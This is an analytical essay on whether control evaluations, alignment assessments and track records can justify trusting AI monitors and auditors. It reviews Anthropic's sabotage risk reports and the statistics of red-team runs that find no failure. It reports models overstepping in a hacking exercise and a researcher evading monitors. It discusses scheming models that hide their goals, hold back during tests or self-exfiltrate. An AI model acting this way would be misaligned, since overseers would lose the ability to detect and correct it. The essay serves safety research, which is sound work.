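A judge can get the result wrong without scheming. Anthropic first looked for the cybersecurity incidents with an AI-run search, which missed a set of transcripts. The fourth incident came to light only after staff found those transcripts while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic also found that one group of its monitors would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat it as having no real stakes.

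The developer can avoid this regress wherever it can check the result without relying on an untrusted model's judgment. Server logs may show whether a file was sent outside the company. People who planted the sabotage know what the monitor should have flagged, and people who gave a model organism its flaw know what the auditor should have found. A weaker, trusted model can score the simpler cases. But none of these methods can easily establish whether a long audit report would have misled a careful reader. The regress is therefore mostly a matter of cost and good test design for a monitor with a narrow output, but it remains a serious problem for an auditor.

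### Whether to hand over the judgement at all

Any plan to have AI do alignment work has the same circularity. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* calls it a chicken-and-egg problem and quotes Carlsmith, who argues that AI systems able to help meaningfully with safety would also be able to disempower humanity. The systems would therefore need to be substantially aligned before developers could use them safely. The alignment researchers Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and of no consensus on what would be good enough.

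A more sweeping objection is that developers should not let AI evaluate alignment at all, however well it performs in tests. This objection distinguishes deciding what counts as misalignment from checking whether a particular model shows it. People can verify the checking against the standard they have set, but they have no further standard for verifying that one. Written principles are too general to settle every case, so whoever applies them has to use judgement.

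People do accept judgements they can't verify. A scientist relies on results she has no time to reproduce, partly because her colleagues can challenge the researchers who produced them and hold those researchers responsible. Nobody can hold a model responsible in that way. On this view, the developer would be depending on a model that it can neither check nor hold responsible.

The objection exposes a limit of control evaluations, which is that they need a list of unacceptable outcomes. Suppose a model is asked for encouraging feedback on a business plan and leaves out that the plan will probably fail. One careful reviewer calls this tact and another calls it deception. If a scheming auditor classes it as tact, the red team can't prove that the outcome was bad, because people don't agree on the right answer. An auditor that made many such choices in the same direction could shift a company's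 standard a long way without writing anything provably false.

But the conclusion is too broad. Much of what monitors and auditors do is check facts, such as whether an agent deleted records and then denied it, and this doesn't depend on a theory of alignment. A company can write the standard itself, have the model apply it, and require the model to refer unclear cases to a person. Writing a standard and applying it aren't fully separate, since applying a rule to a new case partly extends it. A scheming auditor could also fail to refer the cases that matter, so people would have to review some of the cases it didn't refer.

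The point about accountability is weaker than it looks. Holding researchers responsible is useful because it exposes errors, leads to corrections and discourages carelessness. A developer can get some of these benefits with a model by checking its decisions, retraining it and removing it from the role. But this works only if people find the errors, and a model that recognises when it is being checked can hide them, so evaluation awareness supports the objection more than the model's lack of moral responsibility does. Human evaluators have no independent standard for alignment either. There is therefore a strong case for people to keep deciding what counts as misalignment, but that case doesn't extend to all the work of evaluation.

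### Two replies

Defenders of control can reply that every other kind of evidence has similar problems. A developer who argues that its model is too weak to do harm also needs a complete list of dangers, realistic tests and full elicitation. A developer who argues that its model is aligned has to assume that nobody will steal or retrain the model, and that it wasn't behaving well just for the test. Greenblatt and Shlegeris consider alignment much harder to evaluate than control.

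Outside reviewers have found gaps in such wider arguments. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. But it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without further analysis, and it was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

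This reply answers a sceptic who wants to replace control evaluations with something cleaner, but it doesn't show that a pass is enough. If two kinds of evidence depend on the same incomplete list of dangers, both will miss any danger the list omits. Only control evaluations assume that the red team is better than the model. A developer can avoid all these assumptions by not giving the model the job, but it then loses the model's help. Shlegeris points out that moving too slowly also has risks if others are less careful.

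The other reply is to make a narrower claim. The worked example by Balesni and colleagues concludes only that one agent in one deployment poses no unacceptable risk during a one-year lifetime. That claim doesn't have to cover superhuman models that nobody has built. A deployed model's weights also stay the same unless someone retrains the model, so progress elsewhere doesn't by itself make it more dangerous.

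The rest of the system can change a lot in a year, though. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its previous estimate of eight months. Newer models have since exceeded the faster trend. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, a monitor approved in January could be watching agents in December that can handle tasks about five times as long. The approval should therefore lapse whenever the company replaces any model in the system, even if the year isn't over.

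Somebody also has to enforce the limit. In companies' public documents, the Oxford and SaferAI researchers found a named role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is complete, but no named role with the job of withdrawing it.

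## The case for relying on alignment assessments and track record as well

If a developer finds that passing a control evaluation is not enough to justify giving a model a role, it can add evidence about whether the model would attack at all. This evidence comes from alignment assessments, which look for hidden goals and bad behaviour, and from the model's record in use. No single piece of evidence then has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

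In the earlier example, the developer accepted a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, but Greenblatt and Shlegeris's estimate put the overall risk at 0.25% to 1%. If a thorough alignment assessment and a year of good conduct made scheming ten times less likely, the overall risk would fall to between 0.025% and 0.1%, which is just within the developer's limit.

Of the documents developers publish, Anthropic's risk reports come closest to this approach. They use several kinds of evidence, including adversarial tests, to estimate the risk that the company's models, acting on their own, contribute to a later catastrophe.

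### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) was the first attempt, made as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy. Anthropic's ratings have risen since then.

| Report | Strongest models covered | Rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
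| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

The argument behind the ratings changed too. METR (2025), which reviewed the pilot, lists the pilot's three general claims, two of which were about what Opus 4 couldn't do. The first was that the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. The second was that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to. The third was that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals.

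By February 2026, Anthropic was putting the model's goals first in its argument. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 began with the claim, in METR's summary, that any model the company trained by its current methods in the near future was relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own. Anthropic now cited the model's unreliability on complex tasks mainly to show that the model couldn't undermine the alignment assessment. The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* used the same argument.

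In April, Anthropic could no longer rely much on its model being too weak to cause harm. Mythos Preview could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, though not with full reliability. Staff used it so widely that it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about. Anthropic therefore asked whether the model would attempt such an action, and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. To answer the first question, it drew on an alignment audit, checks of the training data, trial use inside the company and experience with earlier models. To answer the second, it considered what its monitoring and security systems covered and how well they worked. Control evaluations bear on this second question.

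Anthropic also disclosed that it made mistakes in training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing Mythos Preview. It did not think these mistakes created a significant risk with that model, but said the same standard of care would not be good enough for more capable models.

In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as very low. It had to correct the executive summary of the model's system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks, which mistakenly said "low". The official rating became "low" in August, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the estimate for what it calls misalignment in high-stakes settings. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company gave recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

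None of the main claims in the August argument had failed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long critical reading of the document, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. This reflects well on the approach, since a company that counts a good record in a model's favour has to count bad incidents against it.

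But Mowshowitz also notes that the labels aren't strictly defined, so a reader can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, or compare either rating with a threshold such as 0.1%. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic still rated the risk "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November.

### How the August argument works

Anthropic first lists eight pathways by which a model could contribute to a catastrophe:

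1. It holds back effort across safety research in general.
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It plants weaknesses in code that a future misaligned model could use.
4. It poisons the data that will train future models.
5. It copies itself out of the company and operates independently.
6. It keeps a hidden copy of itself running inside the company.
7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
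8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

An auditing agent that wrote a false report would be following the second pathway. If the report cleared a model with bad goals of its own, it could also make several of the other pathways possible.

The next step in the argument is to classify misalignment in two ways. Misalignment is *known* if Anthropic has reason to think it probably exists, and otherwise *unknown*. It is *pervasive* if it affects the model's behaviour across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and *context-dependent* if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For example, a model that subtly distorts the truth in most of its reports has pervasive misalignment. If it does so only in reports about its own successor, the misalignment is context-dependent.

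The total risk is the sum of three parts: known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. Each part is a product:

Risk = P(the misalignment exists) × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm that nobody prevents

Like Balesni and colleagues' equation, this is true by definition, so all the uncertainty is in the estimates. Anthropic argues that at least one value in each part is low.

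| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful it is | Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | The expected harm is low | Likely |

The known kind includes the willingness Anthropic had already seen in Mythos Preview to take actions it should not take in order to finish a difficult task. Anthropic argues that such actions serve the task and not some larger aim of the model's.

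For pervasive misalignment, nearly all the reassurance comes from the claim that it doesn't exist. Anthropic is much less sure that it could contain a pervasively misaligned model, which it considers only "somewhat likely". Mowshowitz doubts even that, because if a model had severe misalignment across most of its behaviour and nobody had noticed, the safeguards would already have failed. In a control evaluation, by contrast, all the reassurance comes from the safeguards.

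To cover risks the table leaves out, Anthropic also argues that its eight pathways are a sufficient list and that the risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model is low. The first claim has the same weakness as the list of unacceptable outcomes in a control evaluation, since either list could be incomplete. Mowshowitz objects that ruling out eight dangers a company has already prepared for is little evidence about a ninth.

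### Why so much depends on covert capabilities

In the August argument, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods the company uses to oversee them. This claim isn't in the table, but it supports most of the claims that are. A model with strong covert capabilities could plan without writing its plan down, leave its real reasons out of the reasoning people read, disguise a harmful action as an ordinary one and wait until nobody is looking.

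Finding no misconduct is good evidence that there was none only if misconduct would probably have been detected. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a harmful hidden goal. A model with such a goal has a 5% chance of getting through the alignment assessment and a year of use with a clean record if it is bad at hiding the goal, and a 90% chance if it is good at hiding it. A model without a hidden goal always has a clean record. After a clean record, how much doubt remains depends on how sure the developer is that the model would be bad at hiding such a goal.

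| Confidence that the model lacks covert capabilities | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 2.4% |
| 0% | 9.1% |

In the bottom row, the developer has learned almost nothing from a year of good conduct. The 80% row is more typical of a real decision. There, the clean record makes it less likely that the model has a hidden goal, but if it does have one, the chance that it is also good at hiding it has risen from 20% to about 82%, because a clumsy schemer would probably have been caught.

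Safeguards are also likely to do worse against a skilled schemer. Suppose they fail 1% of the time against a model that is bad at hiding and 20% of the time against one that is good at it. A developer who is 80% sure that its model is bad at hiding might average these to 4.8%, multiply by the 2.4% chance of a hidden goal, and get an overall risk of about 0.11%. The correct figure is about 0.39%, more than three times as high, because a model that has a hidden goal despite its clean record is probably good at hiding, and the safeguards are weak against such models.

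This matters for Anthropic's approach because Anthropic said in its April report that the evidence about attempts and the evidence about safeguards came from several sources, "often independent", but tests of covert capabilities contributed to both. The dependence is clear in the August document, where, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the first claim were false.

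Tests of Anthropic's monitoring show the same dependence. METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers, standing in for a model, got past the monitors with modest effort. It also reported that monitors reading the researcher's notes would have noticed the attempt almost immediately, which is reassuring only about models that have to write their plans down.

The evidence for the claim comes from Anthropic's tests of whether its models can reason without visible steps, keep a secret, disguise what they do and misbehave selectively. Anthropic finds them poor at it. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and hide its skill. Anthropic lists this possibility among its limitations. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports the company's warning that models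 may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and may also understand better than expected how the company oversees them.

A developer therefore can't use alignment evidence to avoid the hardest part of a control evaluation. To show that a model is bad at hiding things, somebody still has to get it to hide things as well as it can, and know that it tried. Even then, the claim would hold only for a limited time, given the decline in monitorability that Taylor and colleagues found.

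### What outside reviewers made of it

METR reviewed the February and March 2026 versions of the Opus 4.6 report, with access to an unredacted text and other material from Anthropic. It agreed with Anthropic's overall rating, but its main disagreement was about how reliably the alignment assessment would detect misalignment. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and concluded that there might be more of the same kind that nobody had found. It recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of reasoning that conceals a model's aims.

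Weeks of public use without a major incident raised METR's confidence, and this is the most sensible example of the combined approach. A model may behave well in an assessment because it recognises the test, but that doesn't explain good behaviour in real use unless the model is also being careful there. Millions of users also try things that no assessor would think of.

But in March, nobody knew about the fourth cybersecurity incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic found it only in August. It happened in a test, not in public use, so METR's statement was correct. It still shows that the value of a record without known incidents depends on how thoroughly people have searched for them.

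Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, much more thorough search. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The search found the four incidents already known and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than an absence of reports, because the search was so large and did find the known incidents. But the result still depends partly on the judgment of Claude, an untrusted model.

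A different outside test produced worse results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which AISI had Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice then. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's "very low" rating concerned catastrophic harm, so the incident doesn't directly contradict it, but it does show that a model with a reassuring overall rating can still overstep often in a particular setting.

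The August report received a lighter outside review than its predecessor. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarizes the result as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

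### Whether a good record carries over to a more important role

Suppose a model has spent a year auditing small research models, and people have checked 400 of its reports and found them honest. The company now wants it to audit the next flagship model, where one false report could put a badly misaligned model in charge of much of the company's research. An honest auditor would have produced 400 honest reports, but so would a scheming auditor that saw nothing to gain from lying about small research models and didn't want to lose its chance to audit the flagship.

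A track record distinguishes an aligned auditor from a scheming one only if the schemer would have slipped up during earlier audits, either because it couldn't tell which audits mattered or because it lacked the patience to wait. Both are claims about the auditor's covert capabilities. An auditor usually has to know a lot about the model it is investigating, so it will be hard for a company to hide which audit matters.

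Anthropic's 2025 pilot report acknowledged that its general arguments gave strong reassurance about harms that would require a model to evade detection for a long time, but less about single actions. For example, a model that can't keep up a deception for weeks may still be able to write one misleading paragraph without being caught.

Part of the August argument has the same limit. For harms that the company could still reverse, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, some of them where monitors were watching, and that the monitors would catch at least one and the company would then respond. Suppose, for illustration, that monitors catch 30% of attempts. They would almost certainly catch at least one of 20, but an auditor that needs to lie only once would have a 70% chance of going undetected. Whatever the catch rate, the assumption of many attempts doesn't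 hold for such an auditor.

Anthropic replied in April that it saw no reason to expect context-dependent misalignment to be strategic, coherent or covert. A model might have odd bad habits in certain situations, but those situations would also have to offer good opportunities to do serious harm, which Anthropic expected to be rare, though possible. This is persuasive for a model doing general office work, where a habit such as cutting corners in spreadsheet formulas will rarely do serious harm.

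The reply is weaker for an auditor, because a false report in any audit of a flagship model would do great harm. A habit that appears only in audits of other Claude models, such as leniency towards answers that resemble its own, would therefore coincide with an opportunity for great harm every time, even if the habit weren't strategic. Mowshowitz makes a related objection to the whole category, arguing that the triggering context could simply be the model's confidence that it isn't in a test, or that it has a great deal to gain.

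A monitor's track record is a better guide to its future work than an auditor's is. The transcripts a monitor reads usually stay much the same over time, and people can plant serious sabotage among them without telling it which ones they changed. A year of such checks therefore tests the monitor on the job it will keep doing. An auditor could build up a comparable record only if the company regularly gave it flagship-sized models with planted flaws, and if these audits looked real to the auditor. That would be expensive, but the company would learn more about how the auditor will do on the next important audit from 20 such audits than from 400 audits of small models.

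A schemer would build up a good record for the same reason it would score well in tests. If the company doesn't relax its checks in proportion to the record, the schemer gains less by waiting, but the company loses some of the savings that made the model attractive as an auditor.

### The argument from earlier models

A new model has no track record when the company has to decide what to do with it, so Anthropic argues from the record of earlier models. Its earlier frontier models, up to and including Opus 4.6, weren't able to hide coherent bad goals reliably across a very large amount of use, some of it in high-stakes situations. If any of them had been pursuing such goals, the company would have expected to see warning signs, and it saw none. Anthropic concludes that its training tends to produce models without such goals, and that a new model trained in much the same way probably lacks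 them too.

This argument partly answers the worry about patient schemers, models that behave well for years while waiting for one decisive opportunity. Such a model would have to be both misaligned and very good at concealment. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that models at or below the level of Opus 4.6 became like that without some intermediate failure that revealed the problem. Experiments offer some support for this. Its researchers succeeded in deliberately training misaligned models, but small changes to the normal training process didn't readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment.

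However, the argument is about the training process, so a billion good conversations with one model count as only one case of the process turning out well. If a company had trained ten models and none had a hidden goal, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating an unknown rate without prior knowledge, would put the chance that the eleventh has one at 1 in 12. This is too pessimistic for a company that knows a lot about its training methods, but a lower estimate has to rest mostly on that knowledge, because ten models are too few to justify it.

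The argument from continuity is also weakest when a new model is much more capable than the last. Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview than for earlier models because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases. The experiments on deliberately misaligned models also became weaker evidence because they had used Claude Sonnet 4, which was much less capable. Even without a jump in ability, poisoned training data could make a model very different from its predecessors.

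A jump could undermine the argument in two ways. The new model may have different goals, and it may be the first that can hide them. If it can, its own clean record is no longer evidence about its successors either. The August report accepts that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Mowshowitz adds that behaviour could change well after ability does. A model clever enough to see that a plan would probably fail won't try it, so a developer may see years of good conduct from a series of models and then a sudden break when one judges the plan would work.

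Model 2 is an easier case for continuity, because Anthropic found it only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a much smaller jump than the earlier one. The company still reviewed it before staff could use it, and began with limited use in places where its controls were better. The review was short, and most of its evidence came from versions of the model saved before training had finished. Introducing a new monitor or auditor this way lets the company start collecting a record of the model itself while relying on controls that don't depend on that record being good.

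## How much an unsuccessful attack proves

Defenders and critics of control evaluations first disagree about how much an unsuccessful attack proves. In the earlier hypothetical test, each of the two models failed all 50 attempts to get past the full safeguards. A model that succeeds once in 17 attempts on average would still fail all 50 about 5% of the time.

### Counting clean runs

The simplest way to quantify a null result is the *rule of three*: if n independent runs produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 runs without a failure, that upper bound is about 1%.

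The 3 comes from asking which failure rates would make a clean record unlikely. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 99% chance of completing one run without failing, and a chance of 0.99^300, or about 5%, of completing 300. At any higher failure rate, the chance is smaller. Someone who declares the rate below 1% whenever 300 runs are clean will therefore wrongly pass a worse system at most about 5% of the time. The probability that this particular system's rate is below 1% also depends on what was known about it beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

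A failure rate of 1% still means about 100 failures in 10,000 uses. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000. Only runs against the final version of the safeguards count, because each repair by the blue team changes the system being tested.

According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failures, "but zero is not a rate". By the rule of three, that result puts the rate between zero and 0.15%. The researchers wanted to know whether further training on secure examples made failures rarer, and this result can't show that. They instead make the failure more common, measure its rate there and use that to estimate the rate in the rare case. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reports tests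 of another method on events as rare as one in a billion. Methods like these could save a great deal of testing where failures happen by chance. They are less useful against a scheming model, because a model that chooses when to fail has no fixed failure rate to estimate.

The rule of three also concerns a single attempt, while a deployed model may get many. How fast the risk grows with each attempt depends on what the model loses when it fails. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a published test of two Gemini 1.0 models on a four-stage task. The testers had started each model ten times at the beginning of each stage, and it had failed all 40 times. The reanalysis estimates how many attempts a deployed model could make, counting each try at a stage as one, before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1% (at 97.5% confidence).

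If every failure sends the model back to the first stage, it needs four successes in a row, and the record covers at least 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the model keeps each stage it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and the same record covers only 10 attempts. Sabotage of a company's code can easily fit the second case, since a planted weakness that nobody notices stays in place while the model works on the next one.

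### Comparing a safe system with an unsafe one

Medical researchers have long had to interpret trials in which no patient came to harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the trial followed, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The rule of three uses only the number of patients.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, brings in the quality of the search by comparing two hypotheses, that the system is unsafe and that it is acceptably safe. Let q1 be the chance that one trial finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q0 the chance that it finds one in a safe system. q0 is usually above zero, because an acceptably safe system may still fail now and then. After n independent trials without a failure, the likelihood ratio is

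Λ = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

The likelihood ratio Λ is the probability of a clean record from an unsafe system divided by the probability of one from a safe system. A developer multiplies the prior odds that the system is unsafe by Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 greatly lowers them. Kaur also expresses the result in bits, each of which halves the odds.

AdvBench, a widely used safety benchmark, has 520 prompts. If an unsafe system fails on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%, then on a fixed set of that size the unsafe system has a 59% chance of no failures and the safe one has a 77% chance. The ratio of these chances, Λ, is about 0.77, or 0.38 bits, which is almost no evidence. After seeing no failures, a developer who began with a 50% chance that the system was unsafe would end with 44%.

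Now suppose a red team runs one campaign, adapting its attacks as it goes, and such campaigns find a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign finds nothing, Λ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. This is 3.17 bits of evidence, enough to lower the same developer's probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 10%. At the low rates above, it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to provide as much evidence.

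| Test, with no failure found | Finds a failure if unsafe | Finds a failure if safe | Evidence | Chance of "unsafe", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 0.38 bits | 44% |
| 520 prompts | 1% per prompt | 0.5% per prompt | 3.78 bits | 7% |
| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 bits | 12% |

Kaur chose the rates for the campaigns as illustrations, and they weren't measured in any real red team. The comparison is still a good guide to when a null result is informative. Finding no failures in 520 prompts is almost no evidence against a rare failure but quite strong evidence against a common one, because an unsafe system with a 1% failure rate should have failed about five times.

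The last row shows that a red team's high success rate doesn't make its failures strong evidence of safety. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, five of its failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one failed campaign by the team that tells the two apart. If it broke 90% of both, a failure would be equally likely whether the system was unsafe or acceptable, so it would be no evidence at all. A developer who wants to use a null result needs to know how often the team succeeds against systems that are good enough, and very few developers report that.

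Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result can shift belief, on a given testing budget, the *evidential ceiling*. For results with no failures, the ceiling drops as failures get rarer. Suppose the budget allows 100,000 independent trials and a safe system fails half as often as an unsafe one. If the unsafe system's failure rate is below about 0.0014%, even a run with no failures cannot halve the odds that the system is unsafe, and rescoring or regrouping the results cannot change that. The developer needs a test that better separates safe systems from unsafe ones, or a different kind of evidence.

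### When a red team finds nothing

The formula becomes simpler if the unsafe case is that a workable attack exists and the safe case is that none does. The red team can't find an attack that doesn't exist, so q0 is zero, and Λ for one campaign is the chance that the team would have missed a workable attack if one existed.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a workable attack on its monitor and other safeguards exists. Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 would have one. A red team that finds workable attacks 80% of the time would miss 60 of these, and would also find nothing in the 700 systems with no workable attack. So 60 of the 760 systems where the red team finds nothing have a workable attack, and the developer's estimate falls from 30% to about 8%. A red team that finds attacks only 30% of the time would miss 210 of the 300, and the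 estimate would fall only to about 23%.

Whether 8% is low enough depends on how much worse it is to deploy an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If it is L times as bad, Kaur concludes that the developer should go ahead only if the odds of "unsafe" are at most 1 to L. If L is 100, the chance of a workable attack has to come down to about 1%. Starting from 30%, that would take three independent unsuccessful campaigns by teams with an 80% detection rate, or 11 by teams with a 30% rate.

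These calculations assume a known detection rate, but the developer has to estimate it. A wrong estimate can distort the conclusion more than too few runs would.

The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how to weigh a failed search as evidence. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and for 31 days two ships listened for the beacons on its flight recorders without hearing anything. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) estimated how much this silence should lower the probability that the wreckage was in the area the ships had covered. They assumed that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving a crash. The ships' chance of detecting at least one beacon within range was then 92% if the two beacons survived or failed independently, and 72% if they always survived or failed together. The analysts used a weighted average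 of 77%.

They doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map, which assumed that both had failed. In April 2011 searchers found the wreck after one week, in a place that was highly probable on the second map. The ships had thoroughly covered that place in 2009. Investigators attached a fully charged battery to a recovered beacon, and the beacon gave no signal. Both beacons had probably failed in the crash.

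The 77% was a reasonable average, but it combined two very different situations. Silence was good evidence that the wreck lay elsewhere if the beacons worked, and no evidence if they didn't. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, says that a single calculation covering both the beacons and the location would have been better than two maps, and would also have given a probability that the beacons had failed. When a red team finds no workable attack, a developer can likewise estimate both how likely it is that one exists and how likely it is that the team could never have found one.

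### Why more runs may add little

A model's mistakes on different pieces of code may be roughly independent if it misses a hidden flaw because it happens to misread a line, but not if it follows one strategy throughout. For example, a model that has decided to hold back whenever it suspects a test has, in effect, made that decision once, so a thousand clean runs all reflect the same decision and are not independent evidence.

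In the 30% example, suppose there is a 25% chance that the model holds back in every campaign, so the red team never sees its best attack. Otherwise, each campaign has an 80% chance of finding a workable attack if one exists. On average, a campaign then has a 60% chance of finding it. A developer who ignored the shared cause would treat the campaigns as independent, each with a 60% chance of finding the attack.

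| Campaigns that found nothing | Chance of a workable attack, if campaigns are independent | Chance of a workable attack, if the model may be holding back throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.7% |
| 20 | practically zero | 9.7% |

The two calculations agree after one campaign, but after five, the developer who assumed independence is too confident by a factor of more than 20. The right-hand column stops falling at 9.7% because further campaigns only rule out the same case, in which the model was trying. In Kaur's units, one campaign supplies 1.3 bits, and no number of campaigns can supply more than 2.

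Kaur makes the general point using the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. If a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is in a test, everything the testers observe depends on that policy, so their combined observations can't contain more information about the model's safety than the policy does. Kaur thinks this probably tightens the limits on what null results can show about strategic models, but doesn't claim to have proved it.

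Engineers who test safety software have studied a similar problem. The developers of a protection system for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. If tests are independent, between 10,000 and 100,000 of them without a failure give 99% confidence that a system meets such a target. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens if they aren't independent. In the extreme case, each test repeats the outcome of the first, so a system slightly worse than the target would have about a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many were run.

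They also considered an assessor who thinks independence is probable but allows a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. On the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with that doubt, the assessor's confidence at first grows with a clean record almost as fast as it would if the tests were independent, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. This happens because even a very good system should fail eventually, so an extremely long clean record looks more like a sign that the tests are too easy, or that whoever checks the results is missing failures. An assessor needn't adopt the most pessimistic beliefs, and for modest numbers of tests, assuming independence did little harm. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), finds cases in which a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a spotless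 one, since an isolated failure at least shows that the tests don't all repeat the first result.

Runs can also depend on each other because testers often write a few scenarios and produce many variants of each. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research to estimate how many independent runs the results are worth. It divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. If a developer has 2,000 runs, with 25 variants of each of 80 scenarios, a correlation of only 0.1 makes them equivalent to about 590 independent runs. If variants of the same scenario always turn out alike, the 2,000 runs are equivalent to 80.

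For an adaptive red team, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert makes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. A second trial requires different people, starting again with nothing carried over from the first. Even then, only the people are independent, because both teams work with the same model, and it may hold back for both.

Counting cases of sabotage can be hard even when a study confirms none. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2025 simulated work as research assistants in an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. The study tested what the models would do unprompted, so it wasn't a control evaluation, but the statistical problem is the same. A grading model flagged a few runs as sabotage. People reviewed a sample of the flagged runs and judged every run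 in that sample to be a false alarm, and the study reports no confirmed sabotage.

Another model ran the scenarios and could return to an earlier point in a conversation to try a different approach, so one scenario could produce several branches with the same beginning. Counting each branch as a separate trial would overstate the evidence. Two of the four models also frequently refused the safety research. A refusal is visible and isn't sabotage, but it doesn't show how the model would have done the work. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of not being caught, or only in response to a trigger they hadn't tried. Running the same scenarios ten times as often would do little to rule out either possibility.

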